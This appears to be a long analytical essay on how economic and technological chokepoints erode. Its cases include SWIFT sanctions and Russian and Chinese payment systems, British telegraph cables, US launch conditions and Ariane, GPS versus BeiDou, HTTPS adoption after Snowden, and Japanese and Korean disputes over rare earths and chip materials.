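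The EU cut Russian banks off from SWIFT in stages. It removed seven in March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Three more followed in June, including Sberbank, which held about a third of Russian banking assets, and another three in early 2023. The EU had spared Sberbank at first because Europeans were paying for Russian energy through it, and Gazprombank was still connected in 2023 for the same reason. The removals caused manageable disruption, and Russian banks went back to telex, email and fax for some of their foreign business.

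*Can countries replace SWIFT?*, an Asia Times article by Sharaf and Shahen, calls SPFS a buffer and not an equivalent. The two economists studied monthly Russian data from March 2020 to February 2024. Russia's international reserves fell sharply after the cut-off and remained under pressure. Exports stayed high, which many observers took as proof that the workarounds were succeeding, but they looked much less resilient once the economists accounted for a jump in oil prices.

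Their point about exports is persuasive. The fall in reserves is weaker evidence about the effect of cutting off SWIFT messaging, because Western governments froze roughly half of the central bank's reserves at almost the same time. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) has a similar problem. It uses records from the euro area's main settlement system and finds large falls in payments to and from sanctioned Russian banks. Nölke attributes the near-total end of payments with the banks that lost SWIFT mainly to the EU's asset freezes and bans on dealing with them. It is hard to find a case in which a government cut off access to SWIFT without imposing other sanctions too.

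Russia's larger adjustment was to change the currencies it trades in. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* puts the share of Russia's trade with China settled in roubles and yuan at between 90 and 99 per cent. Settling in these currencies avoids dollar clearing, which SPFS never could, but it makes Russia depend on China's currency. Greene reports that in March 2026 Russian banks apparently did not have enough yuan to meet demand from businesses. The analysis site Re: Russia describes the new payment arrangements as workable but increasingly expensive, with chains of intermediaries and offshore companies that need constant attention.

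Until late 2023 the United States had mostly held back from secondary sanctions on Russia's trading partners, partly to avoid a confrontation with China and India. Under a new order that December, a foreign bank could lose access to the American banking system if it handled payments for military-industrial goods going to Russia, or dealt with any of about 1,200 people and companies that Washington linked to Russia's war industry. Moneyness (2024) cites evidence from the first two months that suggested the threat was having an effect. A Chinese bank that could process a Russian payment entirely in yuan, with a message sent over a Chinese network, might still turn the customer away because it needed its own dollar account.

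None of this won back Crimea or stopped the invasion. In September 2021 the European Parliament called on the EU to be ready to exclude Russia from SWIFT to deter further aggression, and Russia invaded five months later. SPFS and Mir may have helped make the threat fail, but a government prepared to fight a major war might well have accepted the loss of SWIFT with no substitute at all.

### How much access do sanctioned banks lose?

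*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) provides the best measurements of how financial sanctions affect payments. Matvos and Neiman used data on which banks act as correspondents for which others, in which currencies and countries, and tracked these relationships as governments sanctioned more and more banks between 2021 and 2025. Because governments rarely sanction every bank in a country, they could compare sanctioned banks with unsanctioned banks in the same country, which faced the same war or economic crisis.

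Before any sanctions, the dollar network reached much further than its rivals. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list correspondents, 90 per cent have one for dollars and 34 per cent have one for yuan. A payment passed from correspondent to correspondent in dollars or euros can link four to five times as many pairs of banks in different countries as one passed along in yuan. The dollar network is also more concentrated. Someone who moved at random between banks along its links would spend 77 per cent of the time at ten banks, compared with 52 per cent in the yuan network. Many of the dollar hubs are American, so the US government can do a lot of damage by giving orders to a few companies.

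Sanctions cut the share of targeted banks with a dollar correspondent from 87 to 28 per cent. For euros the share fell from 85 to 22 per cent, and for pounds from 53 to 9. These banks also lost yuan correspondents and a smaller number of rouble ones, as one would expect if foreign banks were protecting their dollar business. Banks that kept some access to dollars typically needed about a third more steps to reach banks in their main trading partners. Each extra step adds fees, checks and another intermediary that might fail before passing on the money.

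The 28 per cent figure could be wrong in either direction. It covers only banks that still list at least one correspondent, so it leaves out those that lost them all. But a sanctioned bank also has good reason not to list the correspondents it has left.

In Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions expanded most, unsanctioned banks also lost Western correspondents, probably because those correspondents feared further sanctions or the cost of extra checks. The unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan more than their countries' growing trade with China would explain. In 2021 Belarusian banks' shortest payment routes ran through the dollar or the euro for more than 80 per cent of financial institutions abroad, and almost never through the yuan. By 2025 the dollar and euro together accounted for less than half of the shortest routes, and the yuan for about 20 per cent, more than the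 dollar alone.

Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share of shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point. So far, the banks that have moved are mostly those with little choice. This weakens the argument that sanctions will soon drive the rest of the world out of the dollar. Nölke makes a version of that argument when he proposes that Western governments might promise, after a peace in Ukraine, to stop using SWIFT as a weapon. He may still be right in the longer run, since four years is a short time to change banking habits, and a count of links does not show how much money could pass through them in an emergency.

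### China

China launched its own payment system, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), in October 2015. It is more ambitious than SPFS because it clears and settles payments as well as carrying messages. Its closest American counterpart is CHIPS, which handles dollars instead of yuan.

CIPS has grown quickly, if unevenly. It handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, more than 40 per cent above the year before, according to García Herrero in *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*. Growth then almost stopped in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan (about $27.4 trillion), which the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports was already more than in all of 2025. The number of directly connected banks rose from 79 in February 2023 to 211 in August 2026, according to People's Daily Online (2026), and another 1,642 institutions connect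 through them.

CIPS is still small compared with the dollar system. In March 2026, its busiest month up to then, it averaged $133.5 billion a day in roughly 36,000 transactions, according to FXC Intelligence (2026). CHIPS averaged just over $2 trillion a day in 2025, about fifteen times as much. Some of the growth in CIPS comes from trading in shares and bonds, which would do little to help a country pay for imports under sanctions. Greene notes that CIPS volumes jumped in March and June 2026, when dollar and euro clearing in Hong Kong also jumped.

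CIPS was supposed to provide a fallback from SWIFT, but it long relied on SWIFT for messaging. Several years ago about 80 per cent of CIPS transactions reportedly still used SWIFT, according to 9DASHLINE's *What the Chinese renminbi's momentum means for US sanctions power*. That reliance seems to be declining. The yuan's share of payments on SWIFT fell from a peak of 4.7 per cent in July 2024 to 3.26 per cent in August 2026, while CIPS volumes reached records. Steil and Yuma Schuster argue in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* that use of the yuan isn't declining. In their view, more banks are connecting directly to CIPS and sending their messages through it, so those payments are missing from SWIFT's figures.

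If they are right, the United States is losing the ability to see these payments, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, before it loses the ability to block them. American officials have used SWIFT data to trace money since the attacks of September 2001. CSIS's *Sanctions, SWIFT, and China's Cross-Border Interbank Payments System* recounts that Congress overcame SWIFT's reluctance by threatening to sanction it. Losing sight of payments would also weaken secondary sanctions, because Washington has to know which bank made a payment before it can punish that bank.

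Some evidence supports a less dramatic explanation. Hong Kong's yuan clearing system, which is more than three times the size of CIPS, handled 24 per cent less from March to June 2026 than in the same months of 2024. Some of that business may have moved to CIPS, but some may simply have disappeared. China's central bank prefers a broader measure, which adds CIPS and banks' internal networks to the SWIFT data. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports that the bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, used this measure in October 2026 to put the yuan at 6 to 7 per cent of global payments. That figure can be compared fairly with other currencies' shares only if they are measured the same way.

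China is also working on mBridge, a system that would not need correspondent banks. It links digital currencies issued by several central banks, so that a bank in one country can pay a bank in another directly in central bank money. In principle this avoids both SWIFT and CHIPS. China is also building a separate channel for its digital yuan, which 26 banks had joined by June 2026, according to *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* (Li, 2026). Both systems still require a recipient who wants the currency.

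About 30 per cent of China's goods trade now settles in yuan, up from 12 or 13 per cent in 2018, but a foreign company that receives yuan can't freely move the money in and out of China and has fewer safe assets to put it in. García Herrero describes a closed loop in which Chinese institutions issue yuan debt, buy most of it and clear the payments. Oil exporters have been especially slow to switch. About 80 per cent of the world's oil trade still settled in dollars in 2023, by one bank's estimate, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar all tie their currencies to the dollar. Greene argues that much of the yuan's appeal abroad depends on how easily people can change it into dollars, which gives the US government considerable influence even over yuan payments.

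### Messaging and money eroded at different speeds

The three countries found a first workaround quickly but then stopped making progress. The dates below are approximate, especially for Iran, which was already using barter and middlemen before SWIFT cut it off.

| Target | First workaround | Workaround at scale | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 2010, barter and middlemen | By the mid-2020s for oil sold to China; not reached for most other payments | Threats have won nothing observable since 2018; relief still has some value |
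| Russia | November 2014, SPFS | After 2022 for trade with China; not reached elsewhere | By February 2022 |
| China | October 2015, CIPS | Not reached; about 30% of goods trade in yuan | Unknown, since nobody has tried a full cut-off |

Financial measures stopped winning concessions from Iran and Russia before either country had found a good substitute for the dollar. Iran had seen the United States break a bargain, and Russia had a goal it valued more than access to banks. The measures still restricted both countries' access to finance.

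China matters most for the future, but the last column is effectively blank. American officials discussed cutting China off from SWIFT in 2020 and did not try. A full cut-off would hurt the United States and its allies far more than the measures against Iran did, so the threat may be weak for reasons unrelated to CIPS. In August 2026 Washington was threatening penalties against countries that gave Iran an economic lifeline. *Russian analyst warns US financial threats against Iran's partners risk dollar* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) quotes a Russian economist who warned that China's exposure in particular could damage confidence in the dollar.

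That confidence has proved durable so far. The dollar's share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell from 71 per cent in 1999 to 59 per cent in 2021, and is now about 58 per cent. The yuan has only about 2 per cent, so it can account for little of the decline. If the dollar's share kept falling at its 1999–2021 average of roughly half a percentage point a year, the dollar would still make up half of reserves in 2040.

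The dollar's share of currency trading has not declined in recent years. The dollar was on one side of 88.3 per cent of trades in 2019 and is on one side of about 89 per cent now. The yuan's share rose to 8.5 per cent in the 2025 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, the largest gain of any currency, according to APP's *Use of Chinese yuan reaches 3.17% in global payments in September*. All currencies' shares add up to 200 per cent because every trade involves two currencies, so the yuan can gain without the dollar losing. A bank exchanging yuan for a smaller currency often buys dollars first.

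Russia had a financial messaging system running within a year of annexing Crimea, and China opened CIPS, its cross-border payment system, in 2015. More than a decade later, most of their trading partners, other than each other, still want to be paid in dollars or euros.

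## How long did communications chokepoints hold?

In the late nineteenth century, Britain controlled international messages much as the United States now controls dollar payments. A merchant in Bombay who wanted a London price the same day had to telegraph for it over a submarine cable, which probably belonged to a British company. In 1891 the world had 120,070 nautical miles of submarine cable, according to the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications. Private companies, nearly all of them British, owned 107,546 of those miles, or about 90 per cent.

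Britain had the industry to make cable, investors to pay for it, and an empire and merchant fleet that needed it. Cowan recounts in *The Story of Cable and Wireless* how the Colonial Office worked with John Pender, whose Eastern and Associated companies ran lines through the Mediterranean and the Red Sea to Bombay, and on to Singapore, Shanghai and Australia. Telegrams passed through British relay stations, where officials could read, delay or stop them, as they did during the Boer War, which began in 1899. Other governments noticed. Germany opened its own cable to New York via the Azores in 1900. French and American companies also competed on the North Atlantic, but the Eastern companies dominated most other routes until the 1920s.

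The German cables worked well in peacetime. Hours after Britain declared war in August 1914, a British ship hauled up the ones in the English Channel and cut them. Germany had stopped depending on British companies, but its cables still had to cross a sea that the Royal Navy controlled.

Germany turned to radio. Its long-wave station at Nauen, near Berlin, could reach the United States, but anyone with a suitable receiver could listen in. It also sent messages over neutral governments' cables, some of which ran through Britain. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic cable to send an offer of alliance to Mexico, to take effect if the United States entered the war. British codebreakers read the message, and its publication helped bring the United States in. By cutting Germany's cables, Britain had pushed German messages onto routes where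 it could read them, so in Farrell and Newman's terms, the chokepoint effect had strengthened the panopticon effect.

Long-wave stations needed enormous aerials and a lot of power, so radio was at first an expensive supplement to cables. In the 1920s, engineers learned that short radio waves, which they had thought useless over long distances, bounce off the upper atmosphere and can reach the other side of the world with little power. The Marconi company opened a shortwave telegraph service from Britain to Canada in 1926, and to Australia and India in 1927. The service took so much business from the cable companies that they merged with Marconi in 1929. The British government encouraged the merger because it wanted to keep the cables in service for use in war. Shortwave and the Depression nearly bankrupted the cable business in the 1930s.

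By then, a government with a radio transmitter could reach almost any country without using a cable that Britain could cut. Britain's ability to intercept messages lasted longer, because radio is easier to overhear than a cable. British codebreakers read a great deal of German radio traffic in the Second World War.

### American rockets and European satellites

A communications satellite works best in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where it stays above the same spot on Earth. In the mid-1960s, Western European governments needed an American rocket to put a satellite there. The United States also dominated Intelsat, the international organisation founded in 1964 to run a single commercial satellite network. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American member, Comsat, started with 61 per cent of the votes, against 30 per cent for all the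 European countries together. In September 1965, President Johnson approved a directive that barred US agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellite systems.

France and West Germany decided in 1967 to build two such satellites, called Symphonie. They planned to use a European rocket, Europa II, but in 1968 they also asked NASA for a launch. NASA replied that it would launch the satellites for a fee if both sides agreed that they were experimental. An American memo in the National Archives gives some of the reasons for the strict policy. If Washington launched a Canadian satellite outside Intelsat, France would immediately ask for the same treatment for Symphonie, and a looser policy would also help Intersputnik, the Soviet rival to Intelsat.

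The United States then changed its terms during the negotiations. In October 1970, the US government offered to launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it. The Europeans took this to require a two-thirds vote against, so if all 77 members voted, Europe would need only 26 on its side. In a letter published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, an American negotiator later described the October discussion as "entirely hypothetical". In February 1971, the US government said it wanted a two-thirds vote in favour, which meant Europe would need 52 votes. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change.

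The Europa II rocket failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union was willing to launch the Symphonie satellites but could not before 1976. In June 1974, France and West Germany signed an agreement with the United States confirming that the satellites were experimental, and NASA launched them in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says the condition limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian purposes, which ended the hope of a commercial competitor to Intelsat.

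So the United States used this chokepoint to bargain, and obtained a written commitment. France and West Germany seem to have kept it, though they stretched the word "experimental". *The Symphonie System And Its Utilizations* (Langemeyer and Pene, 1976) lists educational television for Ivory Coast and a portable station to link United Nations peacekeepers with their headquarters. It also lists "preoperational" uses, in which the satellites would do ordinary work so that engineers could plan a real service later. The French post office was to relay telephone calls to La Réunion, and West Germany was to send radio programmes to a transmitter in Rwanda. The commitment kept Symphonie from earning money, but European engineers still learned how to build and run communications satellites.

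European ministers approved their own rocket, Ariane, on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the manufacturer's account, credits the decision to an American refusal to launch Symphonie without "a draconian non-compete clause". NASA had made its condition known in 1968, so it could have influenced the ministers even though the two governments signed the Symphonie agreement almost a year after the decision. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, has argued that Ariane would never have won approval if the United States had sold the two launches without conditions.

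Lebeau's claim is hard to test because there were several other reasons for building a European launcher. France had wanted independent rockets since the early 1960s, mostly for reasons unrelated to Symphonie. Britain thought a European launcher was a waste of money, and West Germany lost interest after Europa II failed. Both agreed to one in 1973 as part of a package in which West Germany got a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle and Britain got a maritime communications satellite.

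The American condition probably mattered most as an argument to persuade these doubters. In the early 1970s, European governments had agreed to prefer a European rocket only if it cost at most 25 per cent more than a comparable foreign one. That limit would not apply if the United States denied them a launch. An American refusal would therefore have removed the main objection to a European rocket, which was its cost.

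Ariane's designers avoided technical breakthroughs and drew on an earlier French rocket. CNES's *Ariane 1 à 4* dates the first flight to 24 December 1979, a little over six years after the programme was approved. The man who proposed Ariane's operating company recalled in the magazine *Via Satellite* that Intelsat, which the American condition was meant to protect, had already placed an order in 1977. ESA's *40 years of Ariane* says the rocket took more than half of the satellite market in the 1980s.

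The US government had planned to move commercial satellites onto the Space Shuttle, then took most of them off it after the *Challenger* disaster of 1986. These decisions probably increased Ariane's share of the market, but Europe needed only a working rocket to escape the American condition. The Symphonie commitment covered two satellites and did not restrict later ones that Europe could launch itself.

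### GPS and BeiDou

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites that broadcast the time. A receiver uses each signal's travel time to work out how far away the satellite is, and with four satellites it can calculate its position. The United States launched the first satellite in 1978, achieved worldwide coverage in 1995 and provides the signal for free. Until 2000 it deliberately made the public version less accurate than the military one. It has since promised not to do so again. In a conflict, its forces would instead try to block the signal in one region.

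China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, even though GPS was free. Its main reasons were military independence, a domestic industry in satellite navigation and prestige, according to *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson 2017). China reportedly spent $2.57 billion on BeiDou from 1994 to 2012 and planned to spend another $6.41–8.02 billion by 2020. That is roughly $350–400 million a year, a modest sum for a large state, but China had to keep paying it for more than 25 years.

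According to a popular story, BeiDou began with a humiliation during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. The Chinese army fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan as a warning. Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, quotes a retired senior officer who said that the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the other two. The officer blamed a disruption to GPS and said the episode had convinced the army to develop its own global system.

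The programme began too early for this to be its origin. Zhao (2020), in *Navigation system's historical timeline*, a chronology from Chinese state media, records that Chinese scientists proposed a two-satellite system in 1983 and tested the idea in orbit in 1989. The government approved BeiDou in February 1994, two years before the missile tests. *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* also puts the first studies in the 1980s and the start of the programme in 1994.

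The evidence that the United States interfered with GPS in 1996 is thin too. It comes from one unnamed officer. Twenty-five years later, the South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* still reported only that deliberate disruption "is thought to be" the reason for the lost missiles.

Another story traces BeiDou to 1993, when the United States wrongly suspected a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment, China's Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS* describes a confrontation that lasted almost a month and ended in September, when inspectors found nothing. The Chinese government approved BeiDou five months later, so the incident may have helped, but it did not prompt the original proposal, which was already ten years old.

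The 1996 incident may still have strengthened the case for spending much more. The system that China approved in 1994 was small and regional, and the retired officer was speaking about the decision to build a global one. But Chinese planners had, by Wilson's account, worried about relying on a foreign system since at least the mid-1980s. Dependence on a rival's satellites was enough to start the programme before anyone had cut China off.

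China launched its first two BeiDou navigation satellites in late 2000, served the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and completed the global system in June 2020. Russia began launching its own system, GLONASS, in 1982, and the European Union followed with Galileo. India has a smaller regional system, which the Indian press has linked to the country's 1999 war with Pakistan at Kargil. GLONASS shows that a replacement may not last, because it reached global coverage in 1996, fell into disrepair and did not regain full coverage until 2011.

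BeiDou spread quickly because users did not have to give up GPS. A receiver can use several systems at once, which improves its accuracy, and Wilson found that adding another system takes some new software but little extra hardware. By 2015, almost 60 per cent of available receivers, chips and modules supported at least two systems, and all of those supported GPS. China could therefore end its own dependence on GPS without persuading anyone else to stop using it.

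BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS, may also have weakened American control over other countries. In March 2026, Al Jazeera reported rumours that Iran was using BeiDou to aim at Israeli and American targets. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, an expert on satellite navigation, who would not be surprised if Iran's drones and missiles used BeiDou. He would be more surprised if China had given Iran the military codes, and he doubts that BeiDou has any special protection against false signals. An enemy can still try to jam or deceive the receivers, but the United States can no longer deny navigation to everyone by changing the GPS signal.

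### Watching the internet

The United States, by contrast, used its control of internet hubs mainly to observe people rather than disconnect them. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began giving journalists documents that described how the agency and its allies collected data on a huge scale. They obtained some of it from American internet companies and some by tapping internet cables.

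Cable taps were especially useful because most web pages travelled as plain text. With HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, the browser and the website agree on a secret key, so anyone tapping the cable between them sees only scrambled data. The software had existed since 1994, but *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* explains that organisations had little incentive to use it. A website also needed a certificate, a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, and certificates usually cost money and took some trouble to install.

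The move to encryption began before Snowden's disclosures. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* dates it to 2008–2012, when Google and then Twitter and Facebook began encrypting more of their services. The disclosures made it more urgent. The engineers who set internet standards responded by treating mass surveillance as an attack that their designs should resist, and in late 2015 a new organisation, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates that website owners could install automatically.

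The free certificates seem to have had a large effect. Before they appeared, the encrypted share of page loads in Firefox was rising by about one percentage point every four months. Afterward it rose by about one point a month, according to Helme's *The encrypted web is coming*. Hunt's *HTTPS adoption has reached the tipping point* reports that the share first passed half one day in October 2016. By early 2018, Chrome users had encrypted connections to more than two-thirds of websites, according to Bonaventure's *The end of plaintext protocols*. These figures come from different browsers and slightly different measures, but the increase from half to two-thirds took about 15 months. At the earlier rate, it would have taken more than five years.

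It is hard to say how much of this came from anger about surveillance. EFF, an American digital rights group, listed several causes in its review of 2016, including news about surveillance, faster web servers, pressure from browser makers and Let's Encrypt. The timing suggests that the disclosures gave people a reason to encrypt and that the free certificates made it easy enough for small websites.

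Encryption weakened only some of the power to observe. Someone tapping a cable can often still see which computers are communicating, when and how much. HTTPS protects a message only until it reaches the website. If a person in Germany uses an American email service, an eavesdropper on the cable can't read the messages, but the US government can still order the company to hand over any that the company can read. In the terms used for sanctions, most of the change was adaptation, because foreign users protected their traffic but kept using the American hubs.

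### New technology and patient spending

| Chokepoint | First workaround | Workaround at scale | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cables, against Germany | 1900, a German Atlantic cable, which Britain cut in 1914 | Late 1920s, shortwave radio | Late 1920s for cutting off messages; much later for reading them |
| US rockets, against Western Europe | December 1979, Ariane | Mid-1980s | Early 1980s |
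| GPS, against China | Late 2000, two satellites | 2012 in the Asia-Pacific; 2020 worldwide | Unknown, since no confirmed cut-off has tested it |
| Surveillance of web traffic | 1994, encryption software | 2016–2018 | Partial: cable taps yield less, but orders to companies still work |

Germany spent years building cables that Britain disabled at the start of the war. Shortwave radio then did more to end Britain's control in a few years than rival cables had done in a quarter of a century. Its developers were trying to make long-distance radio cheaper, not to get around the Royal Navy, and Marconi, a British company, did much to bring it into service. The British government could save its cable companies from bankruptcy, but other countries no longer needed them.

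Ariane and BeiDou depended much less on discovery. American engineers had already shown that both kinds of system worked, so Europe and China could plan towards a known result as long as they kept paying. Europe needed only six years, partly because it had learned from the failures of the Europa rockets. China took 26 years from approval to worldwide coverage, but it had to launch and maintain dozens of satellites, and it could keep using GPS in the meantime. A target that still has access has less reason to hurry and can tolerate early versions that are too poor to rely on, as BeiDou's first two satellites would have been for a global military.

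The burden of switching on each user mattered as much as the burden on the state. A phone can receive BeiDou and GPS together, and a website that turns on encryption keeps all its visitors. Shortwave telegrams reached the same cities as cable telegrams for less money. Moving from dollars to yuan is a much greater burden on the user, which probably explains why China's payment system has lagged so far behind its navigation system.

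## Do traded goods behave differently, and what do the cases show together?

A rival payment network has to win over users, whereas a country that learns to make its own chips or lithography machines can use them without anyone else's agreement. That should make chokepoints in goods easier to escape. But goods are harder to do without in the short run, because a factory that runs out of a vital chemical has to stop, while a bank that loses SWIFT can still send a fax.

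CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence* argues that control of supply chains has proved stronger leverage than finance. Russia kept fighting after its reserves were frozen because it could still sell oil, and most countries do not need to borrow from the United States. But that argument is mainly about lending and reserves, and it applies less well to payments. Two East Asian disputes, over rare earths and over chipmaking chemicals, are closer to the case of AI chips.

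### Japan and rare earths

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Shipments of rare earths from China to Japan then stalled. Manufacturers need these 17 metals for products such as strong magnets, and Japan bought about 90 per cent of its supply from China. Chinese officials denied imposing an embargo, and one scholar later doubted there was one, because Japanese customs records show no clear pattern of missing cargo. Gholz and Hughes (2021), who interviewed Japanese officials and traders, believe that China tried to stop the trade. Normal volumes are so small that part of one smuggled shipload could have filled much of the gap.

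Japan released the captain within weeks, and China ended the embargo. The embargo may therefore have won a small concession, although China was also pressing Japan in other ways. It did not achieve what Gholz and Hughes regard as China's long-run goal of changing Japan's position on the islands.

Rare-earth prices rose several-fold by the middle of 2011, partly because China had also cut its export quotas for all countries. At first, fear made the shortage worse. The Japanese company Santoku held a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste, and its customers asked it to build up two years' supply instead of using any. But high prices also made manufacturers economise, and by 2013 Hitachi Metals was selling motor magnets with less dysprosium, one of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. Some of the lost demand never came back. Japan also paid for new supply through a joint venture that a state agency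 and a trading house set up in 2011, which has since financed the Australian miner Lynas, according to Caixin (2026). Lynas already had a mine, so it could start production within a few years.

Gholz and Hughes conclude that Japan avoided most of the harm, despite China's dominance. Davis and Notoya, in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*, call Japan's 15-year effort a model for other countries. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 90 to 60 per cent, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). In the simple price formula for a target with no production of its own, that fall reduces the price rise from a full cut-off by two-thirds if s, the ease of switching, is 5, and by five-sixths if s is 2.

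On 6 January 2026, China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses, including seven medium and heavy rare earths. Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw material in the first half of the year, 82 per cent less than a year earlier, and in four of the six months none came from China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported these Japanese customs figures in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). In *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) found signs in company filings that the shortage was starting to affect the wider Japanese economy. Chinese magnet exports to Japan were down 52 per cent in July from a year earlier but only 17 per cent in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade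 limits continue* (2026).

Japan was still vulnerable because it depended on China for the metals that mattered most, which its average import share hid. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, puts China's overall share of Japan's rare earth imports at 60–70 per cent but notes that Japan buys almost all its heavy rare earths from China. For those metals, the controlled share had hardly changed since 2010. The overall figure is also uncertain. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* puts it at 80 per cent, perhaps because it counts different products.

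The market's quick response in 2010 did not last because prices fell as users economised and new mines opened, leaving buyers little reason to pay extra for metal from outside China. The American company that ran the Mountain Pass mine in California went bankrupt in 2015, and Japanese investors had to rescue Lynas in 2016. Their money kept a source of light rare earths in business, but a comparable source of heavy ones was much slower to appear. The ore must also be separated and refined, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Japan's diversification will be incomplete until there is more capacity to do this outside China. Japan did not secure 75 per cent of Lynas's heavy rare earths until March 2026, after the new controls.

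China could wait because withholding some rare earths and magnets costs it little. By Fishman's figures, it earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting them in 2024. But China is also vulnerable because it relies on Myanmar for heavy rare earths, as Sanderson (2026) points out in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*.

### South Korea and chip materials

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each sale to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible screens. The Japanese government said that South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News reports linked the decision to South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people who had done forced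 labour in the Second World War.

Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board* gives Japan's share of South Korean imports before and after the change:

| Material | July 2018–June 2019 | July 2019–June 2020 | July 2020–May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.9% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Photoresist | 92.9% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 93.0% | 92.4% | 94.2% |

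Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared these sales with Japan's exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 97 per cent in the first quarter. South Korea's total hydrogen fluoride imports barely changed, because Taiwanese and American suppliers filled the gap. The Korean company Solbrain then completed a plant for very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride in early 2020, and by 2022 South Korea was spending 88 per cent less on Japanese hydrogen fluoride than in 2018, according to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

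Korean firms could move this fast because they already knew most of what they needed. Solbrain was building its plant when the controls began. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) finds that listed Korean companies able to make the controlled materials expanded their production capacity but did not spend more on research. But SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan still dominates the dry form of hydrogen fluoride, which the most advanced chips require.

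Photoresist was much harder to replace. A new one takes up to two years to develop, and Japanese suppliers have decades of accumulated experience, according to the Taipei Times (2019). Japan had restricted only a few types, chiefly those for EUV lithography, which made up less than 1 per cent by weight of the customs category. The import shares therefore reveal little about the controlled product. But the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose to about ten times the expected level, mostly because the price per kilogram went up. EUV photoresist is far more expensive than other kinds, so Makioka and Zhang infer that South Korea had started buying it from Belgium. Samsung's reported supplier was a joint venture between a Belgian research institute and JSR, a Japanese company.

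A Japanese firm helped South Korea get around Japanese controls. Makioka and Zhang also found that Japanese companies' subsidiaries in South Korea produced more after 2019. A government controls exports from its territory, but its firms still want to keep their customers and may be able to serve them from another country. Washington tried to close this route with its rule on chips made abroad and by pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments.

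Park, Jung and Moon report in *Only Brief Success in Self-Reliance of Materials, Parts, and Equipment* that South Korea bought more Japanese photoresist by value in 2020 than in 2018. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell to 65 per cent by 2024, but three Japanese firms still hold 97 per cent of the EUV photoresist market. South Korea had made progress on the older kinds while its chipmakers were moving to EUV photoresist.

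Fears about polyimide supply seem to have been a false alarm. Asia Economy reports little direct disruption, since the controls covered only some types and Korean production was already well advanced.

Japan eased the rules for some photoresist sales in December 2019 and agreed in March 2023 to lift the restrictions on all three materials. South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A new Korean president wanted better relations, and his government had just announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the forced labourers. Japan got much of what it wanted, but by then it had largely lost its hold on hydrogen fluoride, and the change of government explains the outcome better than the controls do. In its own account,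 *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), Japan's trade ministry (METI) cites improvements in South Korea's export control system.

### What happens to trade under sanctions

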